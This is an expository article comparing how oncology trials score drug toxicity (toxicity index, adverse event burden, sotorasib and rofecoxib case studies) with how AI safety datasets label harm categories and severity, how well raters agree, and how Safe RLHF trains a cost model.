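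Most published dose-finding methods still use the yes/no rule. Riviere and colleagues reviewed 722 papers from 1990 to September 2025, of which 491 proposed a new method. More than 80% of the methods treated toxicity as yes or no, and only 4 used patients' own reports. Many of these papers predate Project Optimus, so the figures describe the methods companies inherited, not their response to it.

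A finer score for the same short trial would probably not help much. Razaee and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that designs that use every grade estimate the maximum tolerated dose only modestly more precisely. A trial that covers only the first three weeks of treatment can't measure harm that wears patients down over two years, whatever scale it uses.

Sotorasib, Amgen's lung cancer pill, is the best-known drug whose dose the FDA has questioned. In its first trial, researchers gave daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg and saw no dose-limiting toxicity at any of them, as *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* recounts. The yes/no record of such toxicity was therefore the same at every dose, and the company went on with 960 mg, or eight tablets a day. Tumours shrank in 36% of lung cancer patients at that dose, and the FDA approved it in 2021. But researchers had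 found no sign that higher doses worked better, and about as much drug reached the blood at 180 mg as at 960 mg.

The FDA therefore required a comparison of 960 mg with 240 mg. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* gives the results for 209 patients:

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Overall survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects | 35.6% | 19.3% |
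| Stopped treatment | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The higher dose shrank tumours in about 8 more patients per 100 and caused severe side effects in about 16 more. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could explain the difference in response, but probably not the difference in side effects. Regulators kept the higher dose, 960 mg, and a patient who cares most about shrinking the tumour might agree with them. Nobody could have learned about this trade-off from the first trial's yes/no record.

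### The toxicity index

The toxicity index is an attempt to keep the worst grade in first place without ignoring the other events. To calculate it, statisticians sort a patient's grades from worst to mildest and call them X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The index is

X₁ + X₂ / (1 + X₁) + X₃ / ((1 + X₁)(1 + X₂)) + …

The index counts the worst grade in full. It divides each later grade by the product of (1 + grade) for all the grades before it, so later grades add less and less. In the running example from the first section, response A has the grades (4, 0, 0, 0) and an index of 4. Response B has four grades of 1, which give 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875. Response C has a 3 and a 1, which give 3 + 1/4 = 3.25. The index ranks A above C and C above B, whereas the plain sum gave all three a score of 4.

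The divisors keep the lower grades from ever adding up to a whole point. The most extreme case is a patient whose events all have the same grade, k. After n such events the index is

k + 1 − 1 / (1 + k)ⁿ⁻¹.

For grade 3 events, the index is 3 after one event, 3.75 after two, about 3.94 after three, and so on towards 4. Each new event closes three-quarters of the remaining gap, so the index never reaches 4. Any other set of n events with no grade above 3 has a lower index. A single grade 4 event has an index of 4, so it outranks any number of grade 3 events. For the same reason, one grade 2 event outranks a million grade 1 events, whose index stays just below 2.

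Razaee and colleagues prove a stronger result. Of two patients, the one with more events at the highest grade where their counts differ always has the higher index. *Longitudinal Collection of Patient-Reported Outcomes and Activity Data during CAR-T Therapy* (Oswald, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used the index to summarise symptoms that cancer patients reported themselves, gives an example. One grade 3 event and two grade 2 events score 3.67, while two grade 3 events score 3.75. More grade 2 events would bring the first score closer to 3.75 but never up to it.

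In principle, then, one can work out from the exact index how many events of each grade a patient had, but not what the events were. Four grade 1 events score 1.875 whether they are four kinds of pain or four abnormal blood tests. Scores also differ very little among patients with many severe events. Four grade 4 events score 4.992, and seven score 4.99994.

The proof shows that the index follows a certain order, but not that the order is right. Razaee and colleagues simply assume that the highest grades matter most. This is easy to accept near the top of the scale, since few people would say that enough mild rashes are as bad as a death. It is harder to accept lower down, where the index ranks one moderate headache as worse than any number of mild symptoms. The assumption also requires a grade to mean the same thing in every category. But a patient with grade 3 thrombocytopenia may feel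 well, as the previous section mentioned, and the index still ranks that patient as worse off than someone who has had grade 2 nausea, diarrhoea, fatigue and nerve pain for a year. Project Optimus was meant partly to draw attention to lasting moderate harm of this kind.

Other formulas allow some trade-off. One that Riviere and colleagues mention, the total toxicity profile, squares a weight for each event, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the weights are simply the grades, a single grade 4 event outranks three grade 2 events (4 against about 3.5) but not five (about 4.5). The table applies this formula and the other summaries to the running example:

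| Summary | A (4, 0, 0, 0) | B (1, 1, 1, 1) | C (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events of grade 3 or higher | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the grades above 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Root of the summed squares | 4 | 2 | 3.16 |
| Toxicity index | 4 | 1.875 | 3.25 |

### The adverse event burden score

Unlike the toxicity index, the burden score of Le-Rademacher and colleagues is a weighted sum in which small harms can add up without limit. Each combination of event and grade has its own weight. The burden in one treatment cycle is the sum of the weights of its events, and the overall score is the total or the average over the cycles. The score can therefore count grade 3 nausea as worse than a grade 3 blood result, which the toxicity index can't do unless someone first changes the grades.

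In their own examples, however, Le-Rademacher and colleagues use the grade itself as the weight, except that death counts as 10 instead of 5. They chose 10 so that a death would count for more without overshadowing everything else. Strangely, the patient with 47 mild and moderate events then has a total score of 59, while a patient who died of lung failure in the second cycle has 27. Averages per cycle give the same order, 19.7 against 13.5. The toxicity index reverses the order, with just under 3 for the survivor and about 5.65 for the patient who died, if one takes the cycle in which the death occurred.

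Giving death a larger weight would put the dead patient first, but the weight would have to be more than 42 for the total score or more than 22 for the average. Even then, another patient with a longer list of mild events could rank above the dead patient. The total can also make a very harmful drug look mild, because patients who die or give up treatment stop accumulating events. Le-Rademacher and colleagues recommend the average for trials in which many patients leave early.

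### Which score detects a difference?

Researchers often judge such scores by statistical power, the chance that a trial of a given size detects a real difference. Razaee and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of treatments. For large trials, they calculated that the toxicity index would need fewer patients than the worst grade in 97% of the pairs, and fewer than the average grade in 99%. In every pair, though, one treatment caused more events than the other at all five grades, so the simulation didn't test the harder case in which one drug causes more mild harm and the other more severe harm.

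They also used data from 1,558 patients in NSABP R-04, a rectal cancer trial that compared four drug treatments. They fitted a statistical model to each treatment and calculated how many patients a trial would need to tell the treatments apart using each score. The index had the highest power in all four comparisons, which were between treatments already known to differ.

Le-Rademacher and colleagues found that the median burden score was 5.0 on carboxyaminotriazole and 2.8 on placebo (p < 0.0001), and 3.6 on sorafenib and 2.0 on placebo (p = 0.0042). The score can evidently detect a difference in trials of 176 and 83 patients, but they didn't calculate power, so these results don't show whether the index would have needed more patients or fewer. The answer probably depends on the drug. An index dominated by the worst grades should do well when a drug causes more severe events, and a sum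 should do better when the drug mainly causes many mild ones. Even a score with high power may be a poor measure of what patients care about.

### Whose weights?

Anyone who gives each harm its own weight has to get the weights from somewhere. Lee, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of nurses’ and physicians’ perception of cancer treatment burden*, worked them out from people's overall judgements. Fourteen nurses read lists of adverse events from 334 men with advanced prostate cancer. For each man, two nurses marked the combined burden on a line from 0 (none) to 10 (death). Physicians had already rated the same lists for an earlier study. A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of event contributed to the ratings:

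| Event on its own | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 pain | 5.17 | 4.14 |
| Grade 3 infection | 4.91 | 5.01 |
| Grade 3 gastrointestinal event | 4.77 | 4.14 |
| Grade 4 blood or bone marrow event | 5.27 | 5.69 |

By these estimates, nurses consider severe pain worse than a severe infection, while physicians consider the infection worse. The choice of raters could therefore determine whether a drug that causes pain gets a worse harm score than one that causes infections.

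Lee and colleagues also give the example of a patient with grade 3 diarrhoea and grade 4 anaemia, who scores 5.58 by the nurses' equation and 4.92 by the physicians'. The nurses' equation starts at 4.46 and adds 0.31 for the diarrhoea and 0.81 for the anaemia. The physicians' score does not seem to follow from their equation, which adds nothing for the diarrhoea and should give 5.69 for a grade 4 blood event. If 5.69 is correct, physicians rate this patient slightly worse than nurses do. The pain and infection estimates are safer evidence that the two professions differ.

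Some of the disagreement is between individuals. The nurses' and physicians' average ratings were close (5.44 and 5.14), but the two groups put only 51% of patients in the same fifth of the scale. Two nurses who rated the same patient didn't agree well either (a correlation of 0.50, against 0.59 for two physicians). The raters had never met the patients, and nobody asked the patients how bad their treatment had been.

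The ratings also bear on how harms should be combined. Adding grade 3 diarrhoea to grade 4 anaemia raises the nurses' burden rating only from 5.27 to 5.58. The toxicity index would rise from 4 to 4.6, and a plain sum of grades from 4 to 7. At least in this example, nurses judging the whole patient gave the worst event most of the weight, much as the index does.

### Rofecoxib and the total of serious events

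A single number may have been the better warning about the painkiller rofecoxib, even though combining harms can lose information. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999. It belongs to a group of drugs designed to relieve pain as well as ibuprofen or naproxen, but with less damage to the stomach. To show this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took rofecoxib or naproxen for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use.

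Merck planned its trial of rofecoxib and naproxen around one category of harm: ulcers, bleeding and perforations of the stomach and upper bowel. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, published by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues in November 2000, reported 2.1 of these events per 100 patients per year on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen. It also reported that 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen. It presented this as a lower rate on naproxen and described the general safety of both drugs as similar to what earlier studies had found.

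The FDA's statistician had the full data. Li, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, gives these figures for patients with at least one event:

| | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stomach event | 56 | 121 | 0.46 |
| Confirmed stomach event with complications | 16 | 37 | 0.43 |
| Confirmed serious event from a blood clot | 45 | 19 | 2.37 |
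| Any serious cardiovascular event | 111 | 50 | 2.22 |
| Any serious adverse event | 378 | 315 | 1.21 |

Rofecoxib was better for the stomach than the comparison drug, but more of the patients who took it had any serious adverse event (9.3% against 7.8%, p = 0.013). Therapeutics Initiative's *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002), a Canadian bulletin for doctors, drew attention to this total, which readers of the journal article had not seen. It argued that nobody should call one drug safer than another unless fewer patients taking it have serious adverse events overall.

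There are good reasons for this rule. A total includes harms that nobody planned to analyse. VIGOR's designers suspected that naproxen might prevent some blood clots, but they had independent committees review cardiovascular events only for a later analysis of several trials, and planned no separate analysis of these events in VIGOR. A total also prevents a company from choosing the category in which its drug looks best, and it brings together evidence that experts may otherwise discuss separately. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, recalled in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* that when the agency's advisers met in 2001, cardiologists had discussed the heart problems and gastroenterologists the bleeding.

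The total also depends less on arguments about causes. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) describes how people for years explained the heart attacks by supposing that naproxen protected the heart. Woodcock said there was very little evidence for this. At the 2001 meeting, Merck argued that this protection accounted for the whole excess, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen. For that to be true, naproxen would have had to prevent about 58% of serious clotting events, since the risk on rofecoxib was 2.37 times as high. But the explanation hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs, because serious harm was more common on rofecoxib whether it damaged the heart or failed to protect it.

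But the increase in serious cardiovascular events was a stronger warning than the total. The risk of such an event more than doubled (p = 0.0001), while the risk of any serious event rose by about a fifth. Li tested twelve safety measures listed in the trial's plan, including the total, and flagged every result with a p-value below 0.1 as a possible difference. If Li had corrected strictly for twelve tests, the total would not have been statistically significant. The cardiovascular result would have been, although it was not one of the twelve.

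The width of the category also affected whether a difference was statistically significant. Bombardier and colleagues pointed out that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients whose medical history meant they should have been on aspirin. In everyone else, the difference in heart attacks was not significant. Li's review used a wider category, all confirmed serious events from blood clots, and found that the risk in those same lower-risk patients was 1.89 times as high on rofecoxib, a significant difference (p = 0.041). Heart attacks alone were too few to show a significant difference, as were the events under the separate bleeding terms in the previous section.

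Categories were also needed to explain the total. Therapeutics Initiative noted that rofecoxib raised the rate of serious events other than complicated ulcers by 1.9 percentage points, and that neither heart attacks nor confirmed clotting events could account for the whole increase. In Li's broadest count of cardiovascular events, the drugs differ by 1.5 points. That difference probably accounts for most of the increase, although some patients may have had more than one kind of serious event.

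The total was a correct warning partly by chance. On rofecoxib, 21 fewer patients had complicated stomach events and about 16 more had heart attacks. If the drugs had differed in nothing else, the total would have favoured rofecoxib by about five patients. Whether that would have been right depends on how much worse a heart attack is than a bleeding ulcer, but a count of serious events weights them equally.

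The FDA added the cardiovascular results to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. When the FDA later reviewed the whole family of painkillers, its officials recommended a patient guide that would warn separately of serious cardiovascular events and serious stomach and bowel bleeding. Patients with a history of ulcers and patients with heart disease need different advice, which a single harm total can't provide.

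## What do multi-category safety datasets record, and do raters agree?

Patients can get separate warnings about heart attacks and stomach bleeding only if someone has recorded the two harms separately. AI developers similarly record harms in model output by category, using lists that have grown longer, and they sometimes grade severity. These labels are worth collecting only if different people would label the same response in much the same way. Doctors also have difficulty agreeing when they grade side effects.

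### Early datasets

OpenAI built an early multi-category dataset to moderate text on its platform. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have tiers. The hate tiers, for example, run from neutral statements about a group, through derogatory stereotypes, to threats and calls for violence. The tiers don't always measure intensity, since the top tier of sexual content is for anything that involves minors. Markov and colleagues say that such subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between raters. Their classifier predicts only the five categories and the most severe tier of sexual, hateful and violent content.

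*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a longer list without tiers. More than 70 crowdworkers judged question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories, from animal abuse to terrorism, and a pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Because they judged the question and answer together, a dangerous question with a responsible answer could count as safe. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 judgements of 99,734 different pairs, with an average of 3.3 raters per pair. The crowdworkers also ranked the answers to each question separately by helpfulness and harmlessness.

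### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same university as BeaverTails, extended that dataset's list of harm categories to 19 and added three severity levels. It has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts. Ji and colleagues had found that human raters remained inconsistent even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels before a human annotator decided. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of the finished labels, and human inspectors then checked a further sample.

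The definitions of the three levels, with one example each, are roughly as follows:

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example for physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effects; no law broken | Simple personal measures | Grazes and other everyday injuries |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death; may break the law | Government or professional help | Serious injury to one person, even death |
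| Severe | Very serious, wide-reaching harm to groups | National or international resources | Large-scale injuries or deaths |

Instructions that lead to one person's death are therefore moderate, whereas CTCAE gives any death the top grade.

The definitions conflict with some of the examples. Minor harm is not supposed to break the law, but its examples include leaving a restaurant without paying and stealing someone's information online. The annotators' instructions also label advice to beat a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor, because the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life. An annotator who followed the definitions could reasonably have chosen moderate, since assault is a crime and the victim may need a doctor.

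Each response can have several categories but gets only one severity level. One published example, which explains how to bribe an official through an intermediary, is labeled privacy violation, economic crime, white-collar crime and moderate harm. These labels don't show how severe the privacy violation was by itself. In CTCAE, each event would have its own grade. Annotators may also leave out a category if its harm is much less severe than the others. Response C in the running example, with grade 3 for privacy violation and grade 1 for fraud, might therefore be labeled only as a severe privacy violation. In such cases, annotators in effect apply the worst-grade rule before training begins.

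Some categories overlap heavily. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means the two labels always appear together. This overlap is hard to avoid because white-collar crime includes insider trading, and market manipulation with inside information is an example of severe economic crime. In BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.41. Such pairs illustrate the trade-off Ji and colleagues noticed between making categories fine-grained and keeping them distinct.

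A bribe can belong to two categories, so overlap isn't necessarily a labelling error. But anyone who adds up the labels counts the bribe twice, as with the stomach bleed and its symptoms earlier.

Ji and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labels. It distinguished safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy and predicted the exact set of categories in 71.3% of cases. An exact match is hard to achieve with 19 categories, because a classifier that was right about each category 98.2% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about 71% of the time. If the test included safe pairs, which belong to no category, the exact-match rate for harmful pairs alone could be well below 71.3%.

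Severity was harder to predict, especially for minor harm:

| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "minor" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of truly minor cases that it found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The classifier missed more than half of the minor cases, and almost half of its "minor" labels were wrong. One reason may be inconsistent labels, because the line between minor and moderate is unclear. Another is probably a lack of examples. Judging by the published error rates, minor harm made up only a few per cent of the test data.

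### How current category lists differ

More categories don't always mean more detailed labels. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety test from MLCommons, an industry association. Its official set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Human raters decide only whether a response breaks the rules for any hazard and don't have to say which. The test's five grades, from poor to excellent, apply to whole AI systems, not to single responses. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, raters check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct, so incorrect medical advice can pass if it has one.

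A middle label may record doubt instead of severity. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let human raters mark ambiguous conversations as "Needs Caution". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team calls these severity levels, but it applied the "controversial" label to examples on which two sets of models disagreed, one trained to lean towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". A mild but unmistakable insult could therefore be labelled unsafe, while a request with potentially terrible consequences could be labelled controversial because its purpose is unclear.

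Such a label can still be useful because it lets a developer run Qwen3Guard in either a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, the largest version had an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another set of prompts, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The two sets' labellers evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and the middle label let one model fit both by switching modes.

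*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) is one of two recent datasets that record severity more directly. It covers 12 kinds of harm to disabled people, such as pity, stereotyping and dangerous advice. Raters grade each prompt as mild, moderate or severe on three separate scales: how quickly someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Kim and colleagues don't combine the three scales. They point out that dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, while denying someone the vote may put nobody in immediate danger.

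*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one scale from 0 to 10 for requests that combine text and images. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but not lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic harm. GPT-4o scored some openly worded versions of the requests, and disguised versions with the same intent received the same scores. The dataset's 3,801 items therefore contain far fewer separate severity judgements. A request for help with killing one person would score at least 7 here but count as moderate in PKU-SafeRLHF.

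| | Harm categories | Grades or middle labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | Minor, moderate or severe for each harmful response | Humans, with suggestions from GPT-4 |
| AILuminate | 12 | None for responses; five grades for whole systems | Several models, with human checks |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core and 9 finer | "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases | Humans for conversations, three models for many responses |
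| Qwen3Guard | 8, plus jailbreak attempts in prompts | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Mostly models |
| DisaBench | 12 | Three severity scales for each prompt | Humans |
| MME-Safety | 9 | 0 to 10 for each request | GPT-4o |

Some developers grade severity in only some of their categories. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation model with two severity levels for hate, sexual content, self-harm and misconduct, but none for insults or violence. Grades can also preserve distinctions that would be lost when categories are merged. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts sexually explicit content, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse material in one category, but always gives child sexual abuse material the maximum severity.

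A label that is right under one list of harm categories may be wrong under another. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that many BeaverTails labels flip when a system judges the same text by a different policy, partly because BeaverTails has broad categories such as controversial topics. Instead of using a fixed list, the guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026) receives a text and a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and returns one score for that question. It had an F1 of 91.3% on a test with 52 narrow categories. But a language model wrote the test examples so that each would fit exactly one category, which removes the overlap that makes real text hard to classify.

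### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It can look high merely because most items are harmless. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, so two raters who never used that label would agree almost perfectly and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

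A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, a model's harm labels matched one human rater's in 86.8% of cases and another's in 80.0%, but the kappas were 0.33 and 0.39. These kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement with the first rater and 67% with the second.

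BeaverTails raters agreed on whether a question-answer pair was safe in 81.68% of cases. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa roughly 0.63. The same raters agreed on which answer was less harmful only 60.91% of the time. If chance agreement there is 50%, kappa is about 0.22.

This low agreement weakens the argument that a single comparison avoids the difficulties of detailed labels. Raters who don't have to name a category or choose a grade can still disagree about which response is worse. Some of these choices were probably close, though, and a reward model can learn from many noisy comparisons if the errors are random.

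For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers, inspectors, managers, researchers and GPT-4 agreed with one another in 82% to 88% of cases. These figures aren't corrected for chance and don't separate agreement on categories from agreement on severity. The human annotators had also seen GPT-4's suggestions, which could have increased agreement.

### Agreement on severity

Studies with more than two raters often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can count small disagreements on an ordered scale less heavily than large ones. Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

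Agreement among DisaBench's four raters, measured by alpha, was 0.63 when they rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. It was lower on the three severity scales, between 0.43 and 0.56. One rater's median harmfulness rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). So the raters mostly agreed on which categories were worse but not on how bad they were. A developer could trust a ranking of categories from such data much more than a rule that blocks every prompt rated above 3.

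Agreement was even lower when raters judged the models' answers. Two people judged each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. The average kappa was 0.31, falling to 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity. Raters agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues had a fifth person decide the disputed cases, which raised the harm rate from 17.5% among responses on which both raters agreed to 23.6% overall.

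Raters have agreed more on other graded scales. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 for harm ratings of responses to text and images. Its scale has a separate level for standard refusals, which are probably easier to recognise than degrees of harm. In a follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the most common disagreement was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. Merging those two grades would remove many of the disagreements, but the data would no longer distinguish mild harm from no harm.

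Splitting a broad idea into parts doesn't consistently raise or lower agreement. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people judged online comments on ten items related to hate speech. Agreement (alpha) was 0.66 for hate speech itself, 0.81 for respect, 0.72 for insult and 0.55 for dehumanisation. Narrower items evidently improve agreement only if raters can recognise what they describe.

Long lists can also lead raters to leave out labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which most human raters disagreed with most language models. Some raters had chosen one category, such as financial harm, and left a neighbouring one, such as non-violent crime, unmarked, although both could apply. A missing label in such data may mean that the harm was absent or only that the rater had already chosen another category.

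### When models do the rating

Language models tend to agree with one another more than people do, but they can agree and still be wrong. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models had a higher alpha than the human raters on nine of the ten items. Their alpha for hate speech was 0.86, one of their highest, but they agreed with the typical human rating less on hate speech than on any other item. If models share a mistaken idea of hate speech, using more of them will only make the mistake look more certain.

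Guard models from different developers agree less. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Although the overall rates were similar, ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, and more about chemical weapons and explosives.

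*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 ways of scoring harm on more than 3,500 prompt-and-response pairs. Language-model judges gave high harm scores to responses that agreed to a dangerous request but contained nothing useful. Two older formulas that count words shared with a known harmful answer did better. So a model's scores on a detailed harm scale may partly measure how willing a response sounds.

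Agreement between models and people also varies by category. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human raters was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.61 for political manipulation. Human checks need to cover each category, because good agreement on harmful instructions doesn't show that a model can judge political content.

### Differences between groups of raters

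Some disagreement reflects who the raters are. Each DisaBench rater gave the highest harm ratings to categories related to their own disability. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women less likely. These differences didn't appear when the researchers looked at ethnicity alone. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) used 630 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They found that the groups differed in why they considered generated images harmful.

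Raters may also see the same differences in harm but use the scale differently. For example, one may use only 0 and 4 while another uses only 1, 2 and 3. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for such cases. The first is whether responses that a rater scores higher are more likely to be real violations. The second is how well the rater's scores separate violations from acceptable responses. Either trained raters or the rest of the crowd can set the standard for a real violation. If the majority sets it, a rater from a minority group may look unreliable.

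### Clinicians and patients

Doctors and nurses have more precise definitions than most AI raters, but they agree about as much on symptoms. In 2012 Thomas Atkinson and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center compared the CTCAE grades that pairs of clinicians gave to the same 393 patients. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.46 for vomiting to 0.71 for nerve damage, and was 0.50 for fatigue.

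The table sets these results beside those for AI. The measures differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness of DisaBench prompts | 0.63 (alpha) |
| Severity of DisaBench prompts | 0.43 to 0.56 (alpha) |
| Ten items related to hate speech | 0.54 to 0.81 (alpha) |
| CTCAE grades for symptoms | 0.46 to 0.71 (intraclass correlation) |
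| Overall treatment burden, rated by nurses | 0.50 (correlation) |
| Overall treatment burden, rated by physicians | 0.59 (correlation) |

The last two rows come from the prostate cancer study in the previous section. Its raters agreed no better on the overall burden than clinicians do on many single symptoms, so asking for one overall judgement doesn't seem to make rating much more reliable in medicine either.

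Grades that depend on a laboratory result should be more consistent, because two doctors who see the same platelet count and use the same version of CTCAE only have to look up the grade. AI safety has few equivalent measurements. A program can check whether a response contains a particular home address, but no test measures how much a stereotype hurts people.

In medicine, patients can also grade their own symptoms. Ethan Basch and colleagues compared grades from 400 cancer patients and their clinicians in 2006. Most disagreements were by one grade, and patients tended to rate their symptoms as more severe. Agreement was better for vomiting and diarrhoea, which others can observe, than for fatigue and breathlessness. The National Cancer Institute has since developed a version of CTCAE for patients, which can include separate questions about how often a symptom occurs, how bad it is and how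 much it interferes with daily life. DisaBench separates severity in a similar way and uses raters with experience of disability, whereas most raters of AI responses are guessing how a response would affect someone else.

### Information or noise?

Finer labels add information when they cover harms that a shorter list leaves out. Aegis 2.0's human raters could describe harms that didn't fit the 12 core categories, and the researchers turned these notes into nine more, including malware and fraud. A guard model became better at telling safe text from unsafe when its instructions included the extra categories. The test data contained phishing and malware, which the core list didn't cover, so the improvement supports covering more harms, but it doesn't show that splitting a category that already works would help.

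Severity grades contain useful information too, but a single rater's grade is a weak basis for a decision. Averaging several raters helps if their errors are independent. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If we treat DisaBench's alphas of 0.43 to 0.56 as the reliability of one rater, the average of four raters would have a reliability of about 0.75 to 0.84. But this takes four times as much rater time, and it can't correct an error that all four share or settle a real difference between groups. If one group finds a response harmful and another doesn't, averaging their ratings may give a grade of 2 that describes neither group's view.

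The evidence that raters agree is strongest for concrete categories and a few widely spaced grades, and weakest for subtle social harms and the line between no harm and mild harm. But it comes from different projects with different raters and texts. A better test would have the same people label the same responses using both a short and a long list of categories. Until someone runs that test, developers have a practical reason to collect somewhat finer labels than they expect to use, as long as raters can apply them, because they can later merge grades that raters confuse or categories that overlap.

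## What happens when a model is trained against a single harm score?

Developers who collect detailed harm labels usually reduce them to one number before they train a chat model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this that several later groups have used as their baseline. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training with comparisons and a reward model that the first section described. The method scores harm separately from helpfulness but combines all types of harm into a single score. It comes from the Peking University group that also built BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF.

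### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, raters pick the better of two responses overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they have to weigh a detailed answer against a safe refusal. Dai and colleagues instead asked raters separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, so the detailed answer can be rated both more helpful and more harmful.

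Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23, so even the separate judgements were noisy.

The raters also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using the same rule as BeaverTails. Training used this label but not the 14 harm categories it was based on.

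### The cost model

A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels together. Suppose raters consider response y₁ more harmful than y₂. Fitting adjusts the cost model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂)).

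C(y) is the cost of a response y, and s is +1 if raters labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs.

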